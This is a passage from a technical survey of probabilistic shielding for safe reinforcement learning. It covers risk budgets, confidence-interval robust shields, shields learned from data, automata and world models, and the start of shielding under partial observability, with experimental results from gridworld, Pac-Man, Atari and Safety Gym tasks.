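The agent now chooses a mix of actions and a list of budgets at every step, which is awkward for a neural network because the set of legal mixes changes with the budgets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues simplify this by using the fact that every legal mix is a weighted average of a few extreme mixes, each of which is either a single action or a blend of two. The network therefore picks a first and a second action. If the first fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the shield blends the two and gives the first as much probability as the budget permits. In the example with the shortcuts, if the network picks the shortcut first and the detour second with a budget of 0.111, the agent takes the shortcut about 12% of the time. If neither action fits, the shield uses a weighted average of the extreme mixes that do.

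Experiments in six environments compared shielded PPO with plain PPO and with two methods that learn to respect a limit on a separate safety cost. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight of a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits each update so that the policy should stay within the cost limit.

| Environment | States in the safety model | Risk threshold | Training steps |
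|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, fixed goals | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, random goals | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Lava with a bridge, two layouts | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| *Pac-Man* with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |

The streaming task shows how the method handles a rule that needs memory. The agent fills a buffer that drains at random, and it loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. It can fill the buffer quickly or slowly, but it may use the fast option at most 20 times in 40 steps. The state includes a counter of fast actions, and any state where the counter exceeds 20 is a violation. In *Pac-Man*, the safety model leaves out the coins, as Jansen and colleagues' model left out the dots.

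The shielded agents stayed within the threshold throughout training in every environment. They reached the maximum reward of 1, or nearly 1, in both bomb grids and both lava grids. They learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most environments and much more slowly in the lava grids. There the quickest path goes straight through the lava, and plain PPO took it almost immediately, while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or the way around. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the limit but failed to optimise the reward, and the shielded agent clearly outperformed both in every environment.

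Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict thresholds had hurt the performance of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so they repeated part of the experiment with a threshold of 0.5 and three runs per setting. CPO then found the best policy in the streaming task and the simpler bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not find it in either task. In the other bomb grid and the lava grids, neither method had converged after a million steps.

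The shield has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with the exact probabilities of every dangerous event, while the other two methods have to learn about danger from experience. The comparison still shows how much this knowledge helps when the permitted risk is small, since an agent that may fail only once in a hundred runs sees few failures to learn from.

The guarantee depends on these probabilities more than a classical shield's does, because a classical shield needs to know only that the coin can land on either side. If the coin is bent so that heads comes up 60% of the time, an agent that gives all its budget to heads has a total risk of 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the agent and the shield have followed every rule. *ProSh* uses a similar budget in settings without a model, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates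 the probabilities while the agent learns.

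## Estimating the model from data with confidence bounds

Engineers often have to estimate a model's probabilities from data. Suppose the cliff car's moves slip with probability 0.1, but only 6 of the first 100 slipped. A shield that uses the estimate of 0.06 calculates the risk of accelerating from speed 2 at d = 8 as 0.010, but the true risk is 0.028. With a limit of 0.02 per action, the shield would wrongly allow the car to accelerate. A more cautious shield calculates the range of probabilities that the data support and uses the worst value in it.

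### From counts to intervals

Suppose engineers have observed an action in a state N times, and k of those times it led to a certain next state. The frequency k/N estimates the transition's probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. If τ is the accepted chance of error, the true probability lies within ε of k/N with probability at least 1 − τ, where

ε = √(ln(2/τ) / (2N))

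Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples and a sample size N fixed in advance. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval makes the same assumptions but uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the probability at which k or fewer occurrences would have a chance of only τ/2. For rare events, this interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's, whose width does not depend on k and must be large enough for probabilities near 1/2, where observed frequencies vary most.

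| Moves observed | Slips | Hoeffding, 95% | Exact binomial, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 to 0.236 | 0.049 to 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.057 to 0.143 | 0.082 to 0.120 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.086 to 0.114 | 0.094 to 0.106 |

The difference between Hoeffding's bound and the exact binomial bound is largest for a failure that has never occurred. To show with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.01, Hoeffding's two-sided bound needs ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 samples. The exact bound needs only enough failure-free samples that, if the failure probability were 0.01, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 0.05. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, 299 samples are enough, or 368 with a two-sided interval.

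A model has many transitions, and one wrong interval can invalidate the shield's guarantee. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the usual remedy of dividing the accepted chance of error evenly among all transitions. If the accepted chance is 0.05 and there are 1,000 transitions, each gets 0.00005. The two-sided exact interval then needs about 1,050 failure-free samples per action instead of 368, and Hoeffding's bound needs about 53,000. The number of samples per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions, but every action in every state needs its own samples.

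### The worst probabilities within the intervals

An MDP with an interval for each transition probability is an interval MDP, the simplest kind of robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such models as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent called nature then picks the probabilities. In a shield, nature picks the ones with the highest risk:

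risk(s, a) = max Σ P(s′) · V(s′), over all probabilities P within the intervals

As before, V is the lowest risk the agent can achieve from a state.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all be at their upper limits. To find the worst case, software gives each next state its lower limit and then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. In this example, the lower limits add up to 0.66, which leaves 0.34 to distribute.

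| Next state | V | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Near the edge | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Open road | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The risk is 0.13 in the worst case and 0.019 in the best. Value iteration works as before, except that it repeats this calculation for every action in every round. For the cliff car, the worst slip probability is always the upper limit. With the exact intervals above, the worst-case risk of accelerating at d = 8 is 0.082 after 100 observed moves, 0.040 after 1,000 and 0.031 after 10,000, compared with a true risk of 0.028.

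This calculation chooses the worst-case probabilities separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a drone passes two gaps. West wind crashes the drone at the first and east wind at the second, and the probability of west wind is the same at both, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The drone survives with probability at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A rectangular model allows the probability of west wind to be 0.7 at the first gap and 0.3 at the second, which lowers the bound to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The shield is still safe, but it blocks more actions than it needs to.

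### Small errors over long runs

Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can add up over a run. If, at every step, the model's probability for any set of next states is within η of the true one, then its probability of a violation within T steps, under the same policy, is off by at most Tη.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a coupling argument for bounds of this kind. They consider the agent running in the real environment and in the model side by side. While both runs have the same history, the policy makes the same choice in both, and the random draws can be matched so that the next states differ with probability at most η. The probability that the runs separate within T steps is therefore at most Tη. If they never separate, either both violate the rule or neither does.

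The bound is nearly tight. If a crash has probability 0.001 at every step and the model leaves it out, the model's error over 100 steps is 9.5%, and the bound is 10%. To keep the error over 100 steps below 1%, each step's error has to be below 0.0001. For a failure nobody has seen, this limit raises the number of samples required from 299 to about 30,000 with the exact binomial bound, and from 18,400 to 184 million with Hoeffding's.

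For runs without a fixed length, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace T with an upper limit on the expected time until the run either breaks the rule or becomes permanently safe. Their general formula for this limit gives 10¹¹ steps for a system with only ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, so the bound is useful only if engineers know a smaller limit for their system.

This error directly reduces the safety of a shield built on point estimates, but it makes a robust shield stricter, because a robust shield is computed for the worst case at every step.

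### Where the data come from

The only way to collect data about a dangerous action is to take it. Showing that an action's risk is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure. If the risk is 1%, 300 attempts cause three failures on average. Even at a risk of 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 attempts. But a cautious shield blocks any action it has no data on, so the agent never collects the data that could justify allowing it.

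Three methods from 2026 get their data from different sources. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use an existing dataset. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects data while the agent trains and allows some violations.

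| Source of data | What engineers must know | Protection while collecting data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A finite safety model's states, and either its possible transitions or their smallest probability | None, but failures happen only in the simulator |
| Existing dataset | Possible transitions, unsafe states and target states | None from the shield |
| The agent's own training | Possible transitions and safe states | Partial, because some exploratory actions bypass the shield |

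If we know which transitions are possible but have no data, each possible transition has an interval from 0 to 1, so nature can choose any outcome, like the environment in the safety game. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the robust shield then allows the same zero-risk actions as the classical shield. The cliff car may accelerate from speed 2 at d = 10 without any observations, but at d = 9 it needs data.

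### Sampling from a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the risk-budget method to robust MDPs. They sample every state-action pair of the safety model, compute exact binomial confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, and solve the resulting interval MDP. The agent still divides its budget among the possible next states, but the expected new budget must stay within the current budget for all transition probabilities in the intervals.

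If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield keeps its total risk within the threshold, both during and after training. The paper's 95% confidence refers to the sampling, which may produce a wrong interval up to 5% of the time. If that happens, the guarantee may fail for as long as the shield is used, and the failure may not be detectable from the shield's behaviour.

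The paper also proves the converse for the robust MDP. If the software has solved it exactly, then for every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, the shield allows a version with the same reward. This theorem requires that the history of the safety model determines the full history of the environment. A *Pac-Man* model that leaves out the coins meets this condition, since Pac-Man's path determines which coins he has collected. The streaming model that leaves out a randomly draining buffer does not, although the safety guarantee still holds there.

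A policy that is safe in the real MDP may exceed the risk threshold in the robust MDP by some amount e, which shrinks as the intervals narrow. To bound the lost reward, the proof mixes this policy with a cautious one whose worst-case risk is below the threshold by a margin κ. Following the cautious policy in a fraction e/(κ + e) of runs brings the average risk back within the threshold. With e = 0.01 and κ = 0.04, the agent follows the cautious policy in 20% of runs.

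Counting alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If engineers don't know which transitions are possible, the paper requires a known minimum probability p_min for any that exist. When the lower confidence limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another next state. With p_min = 0.01 and an action that always leads to the same state, this takes 368 samples at 95% confidence for that one interval.

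The experiments used two versions each of the streaming task, the bomb grid and *Pac-Man*, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The bomb grid has 225 cells and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each pair required 22.5 million simulated moves. Shields built on single estimates often violated the required threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, while the robust shields met it. With few samples, agents with robust shields earned less reward, and in a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist, even with a permitted risk of 50%. With more samples, their reward approached that of agents with a shield built on the true probabilities.

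The measured safety rates are weak evidence that the agents meet the strictest thresholds. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the results are averages over three training runs. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes completes 15 without a violation 46% of the time. The theorem supports the safety claim much better, but it covers only the environment that produced the samples. If slips are rarer in the simulator than on the real road, more samples only tighten the confidence bounds around the wrong slip probability.

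### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. Safe policy improvement methods start from the baseline policy that produced the data and look for a policy that is very likely to earn almost as much reward or more. "Safe" here refers only to reward. SPIBB, the method that Galesloot and colleagues build on, copies the baseline for any action that rarely occurs in the data, so it also copies the baseline's dangerous behavior.

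Their version adds a shield:

1. Software computes Hoeffding intervals for all possible transitions, with a total chance of error of 10%.
2. It solves the interval MDP for the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one first.
3. The shield allows an action if this probability is above 1 − θ. The experiments used θ = 0.01 for *Pac-Man* and 0.2 for the other three tasks.
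4. The software removes blocked actions from the baseline and spreads their probability evenly over the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves this shielded baseline, choosing only among allowed actions.

The theorem guarantees with 90% confidence that each allowed action has a risk of at most θ in the real MDP if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Like the δ-shield, this limits the risk of single actions, so the risk of a whole run can be higher. The theorem also assumes that every state has an action that meets the threshold. Where none does, the software allows the safest action and any others nearly as safe, without a guarantee.

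The software also departs slightly from the theorem. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency, but the paper centres its intervals on a smoothed estimate that pulls probabilities towards equality. With two possible outcomes and the strongest smoothing in the experiments, an outcome seen 90 times in 100 samples gets an estimate of 84% instead of 90%. This shift shrinks faster than the interval as data accumulate, but a strict guarantee would require widening the interval to cover it.

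Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 datasets for each setting. The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce, and the two earned similar rewards when datasets were large. In *Pac-Man*, which had about 118,000 states, the average of the ten worst shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On an icy grid with holes, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

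The paper uses rewards to judge safety. A negative average reward proves that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a positive average doesn't prove that it never does, because successes can outweigh a few visits to unsafe states.

More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold and the baseline then used some of the riskier ones. The shield also cannot help with actions the baseline never took. If every recorded driver braked early, the data contain no information about accelerating near the cliff. The guarantee covers the policy after deployment, not any crashes that happened during recording.

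### Updating the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* assumes only an environment in which every episode begins in the initial state, not a simulator that can be set to any state. The agent trains with Q-learning, and every 1,000 episodes the software re-estimates the model and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk within the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

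The circular problem appeared in the experiments. When the agent could explore only allowed actions, it stopped discovering new ones once the shield had found one acceptable route, which kept it from better routes in two of the five environments. The method therefore takes a random action on 5% of steps, whether or not the shield allows it. A 100-step episode has only a 0.6% chance of containing no random actions, so the shield gives no guarantee for training episodes.

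The default estimator gives no guarantee for finite data either. It starts with an assumed interval for each transition and adjusts the limits as data arrive, which narrows the intervals faster than Hoeffding's formula does. The estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition infinitely often. The paper also tested Hoeffding intervals, which are valid for finite data but sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

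In one environment, the agent collected rewards near a gravity well that might pull it in. The table shows the final policies' average performance over 100 runs.

| Shield | Steps it looks ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive | 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive | 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| Adaptive | 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive | 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |
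| Adaptive, Hoeffding intervals | 100 | −2.56 | 0.0% |
| True probabilities | 100 | 19.86 | 4.5% |

With the same lookahead, the agent earned more than twice as much reward under the shield that knew the true probabilities as under the adaptive shield, at almost the same risk. The difference arose because the adaptive shield had to learn the model from the agent's limited experience.

Cautious shields didn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of the default method's episodes were unsafe. The first route the agent found looked safe because the agent had the most data on it, and the shield then kept the agent on that route even though a safer one might have existed. Shields that assumed the most favorable probabilities within the confidence intervals left the agent free to look for other routes.

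Repeatedly updating the shield weakens its statistical guarantee. If each of ten shields has a 5% chance of resting on a wrong interval, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 50%. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the number of samples to be fixed in advance, but here it depends on what the agent has already seen. Confidence sequences, series of intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, address both problems. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies them to MDPs.

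All three methods estimate the probabilities separately for each state and action. For the cliff car, engineers could instead assume that moves slip equally often everywhere. The car could then learn the slip probability 30 cells from the edge, where a slip does no harm, and the shield could use those data at d = 8. This avoids the circular problem, but the data can't justify the assumption. If the road is icier near the cliff, even 10,000 moves on the open road would give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong slip probability for the cells near the edge.

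## Shielding without a hand-written model

The methods based on confidence intervals estimate probabilities from data instead of guessing them, but a person still has to list the safety model's states and usually its possible transitions. If the environment is a simple program, software can list these automatically, as Pranger and Könighofer's library does for the Minigrid Safe worlds. For a black box, such as a commercial game or a real vehicle, there is no such program to work from. The shield's predictions then have to come from an automaton inferred from recorded runs, a simulator that can run ahead of the agent, or neural networks trained to predict consequences.

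### Inferring an automaton from runs

Waga and colleagues' dynamic shielding builds the model while the agent learns. It records each run as a sequence of steps, each consisting of the agent's action, the environment's observed move and an output such as "fine" or "fell". It then arranges all runs in a tree with one state for every recorded beginning of a run. The tree covers only recorded runs, so a variant of the RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) algorithm merges states whose recorded continuations do not contradict each other.

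Suppose a walker is near a cliff, and its second step forward would take it over the edge. In the first run, it steps forward twice and falls. In the second, it steps forward, back and forward again, and nothing happens. A step forward was safe both from the start and after "forward, back", so the software can merge these two states. The merged model then predicts a fall after "forward, back, forward, forward", a sequence that no run contains. The software has to keep the state after one step forward separate from the start, because a step forward from that state is fatal, while a step forward from the start is harmless.

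With little data, the software may merge states that should stay separate. If the only record is one harmless step forward, it may merge the states before and after that step, and the model then lets the walker go forward forever. It may also merge a harmless state that has a short record with a dangerous one, and the shield then blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a recorded sequence longer than a threshold, which is higher while episodes are short. With a threshold of one step, the walker would need a further run, such as "forward, back, forward, back", before the software could merge the states in the first example.

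The learned model also has gaps where the agent has never tried an action. An ordinary safety game would block every such action, and the agent could never explore. Waga and colleagues send all missing transitions to an extra state that counts as safe, so the shield blocks an action only if the learned model contains an environment move that makes it unsafe. A robust shield built on intervals instead blocks actions that the data don't support.

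The theorem guarantees that the shielded agent never breaks the rule if the learned automaton gives the right output for every sequence the real system can produce. RPNI finds a correct automaton once the data include a certain set of runs, but the shield may prevent some of those runs. Waga and colleagues argue that safety still holds in the limit if the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows and episodes are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the same action and observed environment move always have the same result, so an unobservable random slip violates the assumption.

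Their 2022 experiments covered seven tasks, with 30 training runs per setting. They compared the dynamic shield with no shield and with safe padding, which learns an MDP alongside the agent and keeps the agent away from states near danger, but does not merge states. The dynamic shield had the fewest unsafe training episodes in all seven tasks. Compared with no shield, it reduced them by about 77% in a car-racing task, but only from 6,996 to 5,623 in a grid with a second, randomly moving robot. The table shows the average reward of the best controllers after training, with the share of safe test episodes in brackets.

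| Task | No shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −147.61 (57%) | −139.62 (67%) | −92.93 (100%) |
| Car racing | 375.53 (100%) | 509.25 (100%) | 622.07 (100%) |
| Pavement robot | 0.93 (93%) | 0.90 (89%) | 0.67 (89%) |
| Grid with second robot | 0.37 (80%) | 0.46 (85%) | 0.07 (73%) |

In the last two tasks, the shield probably blocked useful exploration because it generalised too far from bad events. Shielding added as much as two and a half hours of computing time.

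### Learning probabilities as well

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allows random environments. Its software also starts from a tree of runs, but it counts how often each branch occurred. It merges two states unless a statistical test finds that their futures differ, then turns the counts into probabilities to produce an MDP over safety-relevant observations only. In the paper's grid worlds, these observations were the terrain under the agent and the neighbouring cells that contain a pit.

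After every 1,000 episodes, the software learns a new MDP from all runs so far and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if its probability of avoiding pits for two steps is at least 95% of the best available action's probability. During training, an action without data is treated as leaving the state unchanged, so the agent can try it. The final shield treats such an action as a violation.

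The final shield has a loophole because its threshold is relative. In a state where the agent has never tried any action, every action counts as a certain violation, so the best available probability of staying safe is 0. Every action meets the threshold of 95% of 0, so the shield allows them all.

Tappler and colleagues claim no absolute safety, since the agent has to experience some violations before the model can contain them. The learned MDP converges to the true one only as the number of runs grows without limit. They compared shielded and unshielded Q-learning in 24 slippery grids, which came in three layouts and eight sizes, and repeated each experiment 30 times:

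- **Zigzag paths past pits.** The shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000. Violations fell as returns rose.
- **Walls and pits.** Results were similar. In the largest grid, shielded agents reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents were still unreliable after 30,000.
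- **Slippery shortcuts.** Shielded and unshielded agents had almost the same returns and violations, perhaps because the pits lay further from the best paths.

Agents with and without the shield consistently fell into pits during the first several thousand episodes, even in the zigzag grids where the shield helped. In the smallest grids with walls, the learned MDP had more states than the grid had cells, so it did not condense the environment. The shield helped most where the environment was much larger than the learned model.

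### Searching ahead in a simulator

With a simulator, an engineer can skip learning a model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) use the emulator that runs the games, which can return to an earlier state. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life or not overheating a gun, and tested agents that others had trained with well-known algorithms of the time. Every agent violated the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for all the agents.

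Their shield works on a finished agent and needs no retraining. At each step, it proceeds as follows:

1. The shield simulates the agent's own choices for H steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent carries on.
2. If something does, the shield rolls the emulator back and tries other actions, starting with those the agent prefers.
3. It executes the most preferred action that begins some safe path of H steps.
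4. If no such path exists, it executes the agent's original choice.

With 18 possible actions and H = 5, there are up to 18⁵ ≈ 1.9 million paths. The shield rarely needs to check that many, because most states have a safe path that is easy to find, but the worst case grows exponentially with H.

A short search can miss a crash, as the cliff car on a dry road shows. At speed 2 and d = 6, the agent chooses to accelerate. With H = 2, the shield allows this because it finds a safe path: the car moves to d = 3 at speed 3, then brakes to speed 2 and reaches d = 1. One step later, every two-step path ends in a crash, so the shield hands control back to the agent and the car goes over the edge. With H = 3, the search finds the crash before the car accelerates.

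Giacobbe and colleagues call a policy "bounded safe" if it picks an action that starts a safe path of H steps whenever one exists. The car with H = 2 meets this definition throughout, because the definition requires nothing once no safe path is left. An engineer can at least log every step at which the search fails, which gives an exact but often late warning.

The definition also assumes a deterministic environment. Atari games are deterministic apart from their starting conditions. On a road that is sometimes slippery, one safe path would be enough to make an action acceptable, even if other paths were unsafe. The car could then accelerate at speed 2 and d = 7, which is safe if the road stays dry but carries a risk of 0.271.

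With H = 5, both agents in the shielding test satisfied all the properties whose violations have a recent cause, such as the one about the overheating gun. But 26 of the 43 properties for one agent, and 21 for the other, failed in every run with and without the shield. In *Bowling*, the throw that misses every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss, much too early for a search of this kind to connect the two. Rewards rose only slightly with the shield.

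### Sampling futures from a world model

When an environment cannot be rewound, as with a robot on a real road, a neural network can learn to imitate it. Such a world model compresses observations into an internal, or latent, state and predicts how each action changes it. In latent shielding, an early version of the idea, a learned classifier labels predicted states as safe or unsafe. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the classifier with a network that predicts costs, adds a backup policy trained only to avoid violations, and drops latent shielding's schedule for phasing in the shield.

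*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends this approach to continuous states and actions. At every step, the software samples m futures of n steps from the world model, with the learner's policy choosing the actions. A violation carries a penalty of C, and penalties t steps ahead are multiplied by γ^(t−1), so a future without violations has a total penalty below γ^(n−1)·C. The share of such futures estimates the probability of staying safe. If it is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the accepted risk and ε the allowance for error, the learner acts. Otherwise, the backup policy does.

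With the true dynamics, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples that keeps the estimate within ε with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a learned model, the theorem needs four times as many samples:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

For ε = δ = 0.05, these are 738 and 2,952. The second is four times the first because the proof reserves half of ε for the model's error, so sampling has to be twice as accurate. The theorem also requires that, in every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the learned distribution of next states is at most ε²/(2n²). This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. By a standard inequality, the model's probability for any set of next states is then off by at most ε/(2n), which adds up to at most ε/2 over n steps.

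For n = 20 and ε = 0.05, the limit on the model's error is 0.00125 per step. If a robot's next position is normally distributed and the model has the correct standard deviation, the model must predict the mean to within 0.25% of one standard deviation in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong. They expect it to hold only after thorough exploration, though accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough. Training the world model reduces a related error, but only on average over recorded experience, so dangerous states that are rarely visited have little effect on training.

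If the backup policy takes over, safety depends on whether it has finished learning. Dangers more than n steps ahead also remain a problem. A second network that estimates long-run costs can extend this horizon, but it is also learned and may be wrong.

The experiments used three tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots navigate around hazards. The baseline was the same world-model learner, DreamerV3, with a penalty for violations that adjusts automatically during training. Without any penalty, the shielded learner had erratic returns, probably because it kept steering towards hazards and the backup policy kept braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore tried three penalties of their own. The table shows results for the simplest, averaged over five seeds.

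| Task | Training frames | Return, shield | Return, baseline | Violations, shield | Violations, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 17.32 | 19.15 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 10.64 | 15.78 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 8.87 | 11.23 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

The shield prevented 43% to 63% of the baseline's violations but reduced the agent's return. Thousands of violations remained because the world model and backup policy are nearly untrained early in training. The other two penalties gave similar results and stayed stable in a run of ten million frames, in which the simplest penalty appeared to diverge.

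### A learned critic and a cost budget

*ProSh* does not use a world model. It trains a backup critic, a network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action, and gives the agent a budget for that cost. The agent proposes a probability distribution over actions and a share of the budget for each action. The shield raises any share that is below the critic's estimate. If the average share then exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.

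Suppose the budget is 0.2, and the critic estimates a cost of 0.5 for a fast action and 0.1 for a careful one. Ignoring discounting, the shield allows a proposed fast action with probability 0.25 and otherwise substitutes the careful one, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the fast action's true cost is 0.9, the expected cost is 0.3, and the shield cannot detect the error from its own calculation.

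The safety theorem limits this damage. If the critic's largest error over all states and actions is Δ (here an error, not an accepted risk) and γ is the discount factor for costs, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the excess can be 200 times the critic's error. The paper's summary of its results gives a smaller factor, about 100, so the exact factor is uncertain. The bound applies throughout training but is weak at first, when the critic may be far off. Engineers can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin. The critic's error goes to zero for tabular Q-learning with enough exploration, and for neural networks under stronger conditions. Shielding is proven to preserve the best reward only in deterministic environments.

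The 2025 experiments compared *ProSh* with five other cost-limiting methods on six simulated robot tasks, using three seeds. In the two speed-limited tasks, *ProSh* kept its average cost below the limit throughout training, and in the two circling tasks it did so after a short initial phase. In the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, its average cost was near or below the limit, but some runs exceeded it. PPO-Saute, which tracks the remaining budget in the agent's state, was safer in these two tasks but earned almost no reward. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward than *ProSh* but exceeded the limit. A limit on average cost is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the probability of any violation, because individual runs can still have very high costs.

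*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar check to agents that adapt by reading a record of their recent experience. It compares the remaining budget with a critic's estimate of future cost, which is based on a learned latent state. The network that predicts the next latent state helps in training but does not choose actions.

### What a user can check

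Each guarantee rests on a condition that the user would want to verify before trusting the shield.

| Method | What must be true | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic shielding | The learned automaton gives the right output for every possible sequence, and observed moves determine every result | Whether a new run contradicts the automaton, but not whether a later one will |
| Shields from learned MDPs (Tappler and colleagues) | The learned probabilities are close to the true ones; no bound covers finite data | Whether predicted frequencies match new runs |
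| Bounded prescience | The simulator matches the environment, and no danger lies beyond H steps | The match, if the agent stays in the emulator; the horizon only by testing |
| Approximate model-based shielding | The world model is accurate in every state, and the backup policy works | Accuracy only in states the agent has visited |
| *ProSh* | The critic's largest error is small | Predicted against observed costs in visited states |

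The user can fully check only the simulator's condition, and only if the agent never runs outside the simulator. The learned models are likely to have their worst errors in states the agent has rarely visited, where the user has the least data to test them.

Engineers can avoid relying on the theorems by testing the finished system. They freeze the policy and its shield, then count violations over many independent runs. As with a single untested action, if 299 runs produce no violation, engineers can be 95% confident that the risk per run is below 1%. The test works for any of these methods, but its result applies only to the test environment, and it comes too late to protect the agent during training.

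## Shielding an agent that cannot see the full state

So far, the shield has received enough information to determine the exact state of its model. Real sensors often provide less. A robot may see only the cells next to it, and a distance sensor may round its readings. The standard model for such cases is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to an MDP a finite set of observations and a probability O(z | s) of receiving observation z in state s. The agent receives z but not s, so it has to choose its actions based on the history of its observations and actions.

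Suppose the cliff car drives at speed 2 and its sensor reports distances in pairs, such as "9 or 10". Accelerating is safe at d = 10, but at d = 9 three slips in a row would take the car over the edge. The shield cannot distinguish the two cases, so it has to block accelerating. It can still allow coasting and braking, which are safe at both distances.

A shield that tolerates no risk still blocks accelerating even if earlier readings show that the distance is 10 with probability 0.999. If each move slips with probability 0.1, accelerating then carries a risk of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

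### Beliefs and belief supports

A belief b gives the probability of each state, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N, summed over all states s

The constant N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief support B is the set of states the agent might be in, which are those with a probability above zero. It has a simpler update:

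B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B}

This rule needs only the graph of the POMDP, meaning which transitions and observations are possible. For example, if the car coasts from the support {9, 10} at speed 2, it moves two cells, or three if it slips, and ends up at 6, 7 or 8. The reading "7 or 8" leaves the support {7, 8}, while "5 or 6" leaves only 6. With the probabilities above, 8 is about nine times as likely as 7 after the reading "7 or 8", but any other probabilities above zero would give the same support.

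### Why only the support matters

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) compute shields for reach-avoid specifications in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. These specifications require the agent to enter a bad state with probability 0 and reach a goal state with probability 1. A belief is winning if some policy meets both requirements when starting from it. Whether a belief is winning depends only on its support.

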